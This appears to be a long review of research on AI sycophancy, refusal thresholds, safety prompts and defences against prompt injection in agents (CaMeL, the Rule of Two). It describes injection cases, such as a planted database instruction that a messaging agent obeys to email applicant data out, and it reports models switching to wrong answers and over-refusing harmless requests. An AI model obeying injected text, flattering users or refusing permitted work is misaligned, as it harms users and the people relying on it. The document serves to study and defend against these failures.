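In the pushback experiment, the model first chose among four options, one of them correct. The researchers then offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its first answer. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the model chose the fifth option. The table gives the average rates for the seven models, in percent.

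| Subject | All questions | Model certain | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Treatment | 26.6 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 12.6 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 19.2 | 16.2 | 29.9 |

Models switched more often when they were uncertain, by 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points on average. The largest difference was in economics, where Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the questions where it was certain and 77.2% of those where it was not. In business, however, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about equally often whether it was certain or not.

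Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy" and conclude that earlier tests overestimated sycophancy. Their averages support this, but the overestimate is small. Excluding the uncertain questions lowers the average switch rate by 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points, because most switching happened on questions where the models were certain. Even Llama's dramatic result in economics concerns few questions, since its rates imply that it was uncertain on about 4% of the 844 economics questions, or around 35. Uncertainty mattered more for GPT-5.4 in business, where the switch rate was 20.4% overall and 13.9% when the model was certain.

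Two further experiments varied the suggestion and its source. In the first, the researchers suggested the wrong option that the model had chosen most often before. Models switched more often, even when they were certain. But on a question that the model tends to get wrong, that option is the answer it tends to give. The researchers had left it out of the first four choices, so a model that switched to it may have returned to what it would have said anyway.

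The second experiment kept the suggestion the same but varied who was said to support it. The user presented it neutrally, as a personal belief, or as the view of an expert such as the attending physician. Models were generally more likely to switch answers as the claimed expertise increased, but the pattern differed between models. On the economics questions, expert backing made Mistral and Qwen switch more often overall, while for GPT-5.4 it mainly strengthened the effect of uncertainty on switching.

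It is debatable whether deference to an expert is a fault. Social psychologists distinguish going along with others to avoid conflict from doing so because the others may know better. Guo and colleagues apply this distinction to models, and suggest that an assistant for doctors should stay open to expert correction while one for patients should hold its position more firmly. But the model usually cannot check a claim of expertise, just as an agent cannot check an approval it knows only from an email.

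The experiment also does not fully support the label "pure sycophancy". The neutral message only asked the model to consider another option and make a final decision. A model might treat that request as evidence that its first answer was wrong, even if it had no tendency to please. The researchers also did not compare these models with versions from before the later stages of training, so they could not show that such training caused the switching. They list this comparison as future work. The experiment does establish that a change of answer has more than one possible cause. If a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, more training against flattery would not supply that knowledge.

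Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the responses to the drug requests, since those models could match the two names to the same drug. It might explain more of the results in a test on rare diseases. Testers can check this by measuring how consistently a model answers before anyone challenges it.

### Whether these tests measure sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' answers as sycophantic. They argue that this matters because sycophancy is an attempt to win a person's approval. Only one study used human raters, and those raters assessed the model's overall performance.

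Batzner and colleagues also object to the methods used to measure sycophancy. Some researchers describe the user to the model, for instance as a doctoral student, and check whether its answers shift to suit them. This can confuse sycophancy with reasonable personalization. Others ask the model whether it is sure, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary test of robustness. A third method uses a second language model to judge the answers, which introduces that model's own biases. When no people have judged the answers, Batzner and colleagues recommend more neutral terms than "sycophancy", such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

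Renaming the behaviour would answer much of this objection, and much of Germani and Spitale's. A note that tells patients to avoid a drug under one name and recommends it under another is wrong whether or not the reader feels flattered. The rates at which models comply with drug requests and switch answers under pushback measure behaviour, whatever researchers call it. Separating certain from uncertain answers also provides some of the finer distinctions that Batzner and colleagues want.

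Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes chose sycophantic answers over correct ones, but this finding does not show whether those people recognized the sycophancy.

The objection is stronger against claims about the effect on users. When a model switches its answer on a multiple-choice test, the result cannot show whether a patient would have believed or acted on the new answer. Asking people whether an answer seemed sycophantic would not show this either, since flattery may work best on those who don't notice it. A more useful experiment would give similar people either agreeable or independent answers to the same question and compare their decisions.

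### Scripted users and real ones

Most of these experiments use prompts that researchers wrote or selected, and even prompts from real conversations lose much of their context. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how 16 models decline requests, used 200 harmful prompts, 68 from a large set of real chats and 132 from a benchmark. The researchers kept only prompts labelled unsafe under a classification scheme, balanced most of the set across 14 categories and limited the most frequent kinds of harm.

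Testing models on a fixed set of requests makes comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't show how often people make each kind of request. Suppose a model complies with 5% of requests for help with fraud and 20% of requests about weapons. If it receives 10,000 requests about fraud and ten about weapons, it gives 500 harmful answers about fraud and two about weapons. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would make weapons look like the larger problem by count, with four times as many harmful answers.

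A scripted user also follows the same plan whatever the model does. In the pushback experiment, the second message followed every first answer, and the conversation then ended. A real user might accept the model's explanation and drop the objection, or return with a better argument. Someone determined to get a harmful answer can start a new conversation and try other wordings, so a refusal rate from single attempts may overstate how well the model resists that person. The rate may be about right for a user who asked carelessly and gives up after one refusal.

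Scripted conversations also can't show why people ask a question. The same question about a poison might come from a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner, and a judge who reads only the reply will give all three conversations the same score. Records of real conversations could show how common such questions are, but rarely what the user did with the answer.

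## Experiments on permissive prompts, training and refusal thresholds

An operator can make a model stricter or more permissive by rewriting its system prompt, and a developer can do the same by retraining it. Researchers have varied system prompts and training, then counted unsafe answers to harmful requests (harmful compliance) and refusals of harmless ones (over-refusal). Both counts are necessary because a model that refuses everything has no harmful compliance but also refuses every harmless request.

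### Two errors and one threshold

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* defines the two errors as rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal, given a harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer, given a harmful request)

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses every request above some threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the model refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the model has to get better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

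Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these two things separately. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

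The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If a new system prompt raises the refusal rate for harmful requests to 95% and d′ stays the same, the refusal rate for harmless requests rises to about 18%. If the rate for harmless requests stays at 10%, the prompt has made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

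### Safety instructions in the system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, including prompts that prioritized answering, refusing or asking for clarification. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused (measured by c), rather than how well they distinguished requests they should refuse from those they should answer (measured by d′). After accounting for other factors, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in c but only 8% of the variation in d′. By the same measure, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in each.

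All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusal than under prompts that prioritized answering. The average c was 0.302 with the refusal prompts and 0.553 with the answering prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is within the range of averages in the study, switching from an answering prompt to a refusal prompt would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74.1% to 81.5% and refusals of harmless requests from 4.0% to 6.7%.

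The researchers also wrote each prompt at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named only a priority, an explicit one stated when the priority applied, and the most detailed one also said what to do in uncertain cases. Clearer prompts led to more refusals without reliably improving discrimination. The increase in refusals is partly to be expected, since some of the detailed prompts told the model to refuse whenever it was unsure.

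The analysis treats every reply other than a refusal alike, so a limited, safe answer to a harmful request counts the same as a fully harmful one. This may explain why prompts that asked for clarifying questions had a lower average d′ (2.28) than prompts that asked for direct answers (2.46), since a clarifying question is harmless but does not count as a refusal. The evidence also comes mainly from open models, each tested on 850 requests, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30.

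In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that accept audio. They combined harmful-sounding sentences with background sounds that make them innocent, such as sounds from a game or an emergency response. Average over-refusal rates ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

They then compared three system prompts. One instructed the model to try its best to answer, another to understand the request carefully first, and the third to follow strict ethical guidelines and politely refuse anything that violated them. The third, the safety prompt, generally produced the most refusals, with rates reaching 100% in some cases, although MiMo-Audio's rate changed little. The prompt asking for careful understanding had no consistent effect. Yang and colleagues report the effects of these prompts only on the harmless clips, so the results don't show whether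 the safety prompt made the models refuse more harmful requests.

Their main comparison of the models does cover both errors, because they also played the harmful-sounding sentences without the background. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2-Audio each refused about 83% of these harmful clips, so Gemini's much higher over-refusal rate did not make it safer on this test.

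When the researchers gave models a more specific instruction, to describe the background and work out the speaker's likely intent before answering, over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models also refused less often when they received a written description of the background sounds. This suggests that they had been overlooking information that showed the requests were harmless. The researchers again did not report how the specific instruction affected responses to harmful clips.

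Safety prompts have had mixed results on other kinds of tasks. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose a model could discover only by combining pieces of a long text. A system prompt telling models to consider harmful implications made all three models safer, but its effect on over-refusal varied. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), safety prompts brought small, inconsistent gains on harmful requests about images, and over-refusal reached 43.7% for one model, Qwen3-VL.

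A possible explanation is that an instruction helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones when it directs the model to evidence it would otherwise miss, while a general order to be safe mainly makes the model refuse more readily. An operator could check this by changing one line of a prompt at a time, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok after an incident, and measuring after each change how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

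### Training for warmth

Developers also train models to be friendly, which need not change their safety rules. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects what the models say as well as how they say it. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, using a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers: two Llama models, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

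The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The average error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The article's abstract gives larger increases than these averages, of 10 to 30 points.

The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user added to the question. The table shows estimates from several statistical models that each controlled for differences between the language models and the question sets.

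| User's message | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. Warmth did the most damage when users were both sad and mistaken, though such users may particularly need a correction.

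To check whether any change of style would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Across the tests, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7.0 points. System prompts telling models to be warm produced similar losses, though generally smaller and less consistent than training did. In Qwen, accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated a false belief.

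These controls are good evidence that the warm style caused the errors. However, the researchers' definition of warmth includes validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have taught the models to validate users, which is close to agreeing with them. A friendly style without validation might reduce accuracy less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

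The warm models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals, and most of them did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem. The refusal tests may also have missed some loss of refusal, because they used requests without emotional pressure. In the sycophancy experiments on Qwen models, training to please weakened refusal much more when requests included such pressure.

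### Harmless changes that weaken refusal

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model could compromise its safety even when the person training it did not intend this. A company might therefore unknowingly weaken a model's refusals by training it on ordinary customer conversations.

The warmth experiment shows that this need not happen. Ibrahim and colleagues included conversations containing refusals in their training data, alongside equal numbers of factual, creative and other conversations, partly to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. Refusal rates stayed about the same in all five models after training. But the researchers did not train a comparison model without the refusals, so they could not show that including them kept the rates stable. The 2023 finding remains a good reason to test a model again after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

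Steering can have a similar side effect. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, by adding a direction to its activations. Harmful compliance on 320 requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. Corrigibility is desirable in an AI system, but this direction may also have made the model more willing to go along with people generally.

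### How 21 models balance the two errors

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the largest of these comparisons, measured both errors in 21 open models without changing the models. The table shows some of its results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes many harmless requests resembling harmful ones.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
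| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused many harmless requests and almost never gave a harmful answer, while DeepSeek-R1-7B did the opposite. Airavata did badly on both measures and the Qwen models did well on both, so the correlation between the two types of error across all 21 models was close to zero (−0.03).

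The correlation compares models that differ in their training and abilities, and these differences can hide a trade-off within each model. Lowering a particular model's over-refusal may therefore still have a downside. Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise found that discrimination differed widely between models but changed little when they altered any one model's system prompt.

Models from the same family tended to make similar errors, even across sizes and generations. According to the audit, training after pretraining may matter more than architecture. However, the audit included too few generations of each family for a firm statistical conclusion, and the Llama results in the table vary considerably.

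The choice of judge also affected the results. The two judges, language models from the Llama and Qwen families, gave almost the same ranking for over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990, but for harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Their labels differed most on answers that contained disclaimers or gave indirect help. One of the researchers labelled 50 disputed answers by hand and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41, although these figures cannot both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case. Small differences in harmful compliance in the table are therefore less reliable than small differences in over-refusal.

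### Moving the threshold in one model

Arditi and colleagues showed that adding a refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests too. Aravindan and colleagues measured these unnecessary refusals in Qwen2.5-7B and tried to reduce them. They used 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

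| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests it complied with | Harmless requests answered fully | Answered partly | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 104 (32.5%) | 179 (56.3%) | 124 | 15 |
| With the refusal vector | 45 (14.1%) | 122 (38.4%) | 159 | 37 |
| With OPIUM | 88 (27.5%) | 195 (61.3%) | 105 | 18 |

The refusal vector prevented 59 harmful responses, but also 57 full answers to harmless requests. Only 22 of those 57 became outright refusals. The other 35 became partial answers, which a benchmark that counted only outright refusals would have missed.

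OPIUM is a method for finding a more selective replacement for the refusal vector. It starts with the refusal vector and adjusts it, aiming to match the activations that the original vector produces at a later layer on harmful requests and those of the unaltered model at that layer on harmless requests. The method minimizes the sum of the two differences while keeping the vector's length fixed, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

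With OPIUM, the model complied with 16 fewer harmful requests than the unaltered model did and fully answered 16 more harmless ones. The refusal vector had reduced the number of harmful requests it complied with by 43, so OPIUM lost most of that protection.

Outright refusals alone give a d′ of about 2.1 for the unaltered model, 2.3 with the refusal vector and 2.2 with OPIUM. By this measure, the three versions distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing. OPIUM's advantage is that it gives full answers to harmless requests that would otherwise get partial ones.

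The results for Llama-3.1-8B were weaker. OPIUM reduced harmful compliance from 25.3% to 20.3%, but full answers to harmless requests also fell, from 43.7% to 41.0%. The refusal vector lowered both rates further, to 15.3% and 39.0%, so OPIUM was a compromise between the refusal vector and the baseline in this model. The test sets are small, and developers would have to repeat the procedure for each new vector.

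Yang and colleagues tried the reverse on three audio models, subtracting a direction to reduce over-refusal. The models refused fewer harmless clips but also fewer harmful ones, and their combined score for the two errors fell.

A developer can also change the refusals in the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on reasons for refusing, without the refusal statement, complied more often with harmless requests that look harmful. Stock refusal phrases may teach a model to react to alarming words, whereas a reason has to address what the user is asking for.

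### Judging the answer instead of the request

A refusal threshold based on the request works poorly when the same question could come from a researcher or a criminal. OpenAI's model o3 gave full technical details when asked one neutrally worded question about a hazard, but refused a blunter request for the same details. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 to address this. The method rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can, and assesses safety by what the answer contains.

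The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or offering a safer alternative, also counts towards h. Suppose a fully detailed dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview.

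The formula also lets a higher helpfulness score offset a somewhat lower safety score. A slightly unsafe answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 would earn 0.72, more than the safe overview. How well the method works therefore depends on how severely the safety scorer marks down borderline answers.

The user's stated intent still matters. Under OpenAI's policy, the model can give a broad overview of common car theft methods, for example, but should refuse to provide otherwise allowed information if the user clearly intends harm.

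Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new training method improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were less severe.

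They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to a separate set of biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the first comparison is better evidence for the method.

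Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. For the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the older method's model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older method's model more helpful in 30%.

These are a developer's results for its own method, and the scoring partly explains one of the main gains. Automated helpfulness ratings on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but that scale rates a bare refusal lowest and a refusal with safety advice higher. A model can therefore gain a point without answering any more of the question. The human comparisons are better evidence that people found the replies more useful.

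Limited answers may also be unsafe in combination. A user could ask for several general explanations in separate conversations and assemble them. Scoring each answer separately would not detect this. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a more cautious approach, which keeps the refusal but improves its explanation and suggestions.

### The case for permissive defaults

Refusals can prevent some harm, but they can also block harmless requests. In the audit, Llama-3-8B refused to help a user plan a website for debate about free speech and rejected a message in which someone expressed pride in being Jewish. A rule meant to protect a group can therefore make an assistant less useful to that group's members. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

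The number of people affected depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, switching the model in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.4, from the answering prompt to the refusal prompt would stop about 74 more harmful requests and refuse about 2,700 more harmless ones. If half of the requests were harmful, the switch would stop about 3,700 more harmful requests and refuse 1,350 more harmless ones. The stricter prompt could still be the better choice in the first case if each harmful answer might cause a serious injury and each mistaken refusal delayed the user by only a minute.

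Refused users may also turn to a less guarded model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, which gave unsafe answers to almost 30% of the harmful requests in the audit. If the other model is just as capable, the refusal prevents little harm, and the original developer can no longer warn the user or suggest a safer approach. If the guarded model is much more capable than the alternatives, its refusal withholds help that the user cannot easily replace. These experiments did not track users after a refusal, so they provide no estimate of how many switch models and how many give up.

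The argument for permissiveness is strongest where harmful requests are rare, the possible harm is small and the information is easy to find elsewhere. It is much weaker for detailed help with biological weapons. It also applies mainly to text answers, because a permissive agent can act on a mistaken judgment, and the damage then depends partly on what the agent is allowed to do.

A stricter threshold for harmful requests would also do little against most prompt injections, since the injected instructions are usually harmless in themselves.

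## Experiments on what agents are permitted to do

An injected order to forward a file does no harm in a chat product that can only write text, but an email assistant that obeys it sends the file to the attacker. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on the agent's permissions, which an operator can change without retraining the model.

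### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three permissions that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, because the agent has to have access to the data, read the attacker's instructions, and send the data out. Email is one way to send it, and loading an image from the web is another, because the agent can put the data in the image's address.

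Users often create this combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can then fix it. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

An agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three elements of the lethal trifecta to remove, according to Willison's posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”. In 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. An injection can still distort the answer the user reads.

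Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting files and making payments, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta says an email assistant can comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working in a test environment without real private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first and then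 lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

An assistant that reads only its owner's files and can delete them satisfies the rule but may still delete the wrong ones. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer.

### Risk as a product of three factors

The expected loss from prompt injection on one task is:

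expected loss = P(hostile content) × P(agent obeys it) × loss if it obeys

The second probability applies only to tasks with hostile content, and the loss depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose an assistant carries out 10,000 tasks a year and one in 1,000 contains hostile content. The assistant follows the hostile instructions in 5% of those cases, and each successful attack costs the assistant's owner $20,000. The assistant then encounters hostile content ten times a year and follows it 0.5 times on average, for an expected annual loss of $10,000. The table changes one factor at a time, and all the numbers in the example and the table are invented.

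| Change | Tasks with hostile content | Chance of obeying | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Read mail only from known senders | 0.01% | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Use a more resistant model | 0.1% | 1% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Block mail to outside addresses | 0.1% | 5% | $500 | $250 |

Different numbers would change which measure looks best. But attackers can raise the first two factors by sending more messages and improving them. If 50 attempts each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. With the more resistant model, it is still about 40%. Sending more messages does not help an attacker make payments through an assistant that has no access to a bank account.

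*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permissions separately from the model's resistance to injection. The researchers assume that the model has already followed the injected instructions and insert the malicious tool call directly, so only limits outside the model can stop it. Even without those limits, some attacks failed, for instance because the agent had not yet retrieved the data that the attacker wanted.

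The formula also applies to over-compliance. The first factor becomes the chance that a task gives the agent an opportunity to overstep, and the second becomes the chance that the agent does so. The third factor stays the same, so limiting permissions can reduce the harm from both prompt injection and over-compliance.

### How CaMeL handles one email task

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a system that limits what untrusted content can make an agent do. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. The planner model chooses the actions and never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that content instead.

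*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address.
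2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and labels it untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

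Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The quarantined model has no tool for this, and the program contains no such step. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return a false address. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that Willison's original design had no protection against this, and CaMeL added the labels and policies to prevent it.

The protection depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through an email task with a policy that checks the subject and body but not the recipient. The recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted label, but the message still passes the check.

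CaMeL's policies also examine only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A check on a single call cannot enforce this. Their extension checks the possible paths through the planner's program against such rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network without approval, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and revises the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

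### The cost in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a test of CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 cases and SecureClaw in 356. SecureClaw lets the agent decide each step as it goes, and a small share of the attacks on it succeeded.

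The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for this comparison, and the loss in task success may differ in other set-ups. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 industrial asset-management tasks that required several agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had first added full descriptions of what each tool returns, which the planner needs because it writes the code that processes a tool's output before any output exists.

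Most of the failures arose because the planner had to commit to a program in advance. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second file can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner anticipated the need. In other cases, an agent called by the program could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as normal.

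*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner ran only once, the token overhead was 1.88×, compared with 29.6× for a system that called its planner at every step. An attacker could still mislead the agent within its plan. The researchers' strongest check had trouble distinguishing fake cookie banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks.

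### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent messages. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

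The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

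Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions, and the receiving planner never sees the data. They tested it with 949 attack cases per model on a version of AgentDojo that they had adapted for several agents. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

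| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the original CaMeL. The further gain from multi-CaMeL is based on about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, and multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate on the asset-management benchmark by another 3.2 percentage points. The two strongest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's record of zero successful attacks may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

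Multi-CaMeL also inherits a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter can label a result as trusted even when untrusted data determined which part of the program ran. The software may therefore fall short of the design's guarantee.

### Legitimate instructions in documents

Critics often object that isolation also blocks instructions the user wants the agent to follow. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, a planner that never reads the list cannot plan the work.

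This is a real limitation, but it affects fewer tasks than it might seem. Often the user has already named the action and a document only supplies details, such as the amount on an invoice. The planner can write the payment step in advance and let the quarantined model extract the amount. It can also prepare several branches, such as one that books a meeting if the sender requests one and another that drafts a reply if the sender asks a question. A hostile message could then trigger the wrong branch, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "branch steering", but could not add an action that the planner had left out.

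For a to-do list, the agent can show the user the items and ask which ones to carry out. The approved items then have the user's authority. This is practical for ten items but not for a long installation manual. Luca Beurer-Kellner and ten colleagues write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and that they consider the gain in security worth this loss (quoted in Willison, 2025).

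Isolating an agent from other people's instructions is the wrong defence when its job is mainly to follow them. For example, a coding agent that sets up an unfamiliar project has to follow the project's documentation, but its operator can run it on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or private files.

### How often people approve dangerous actions

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on human approval for difficult cases. Anthropic has published data on how often users approve such requests in Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

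A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are safe, but Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people stop reading the prompts.

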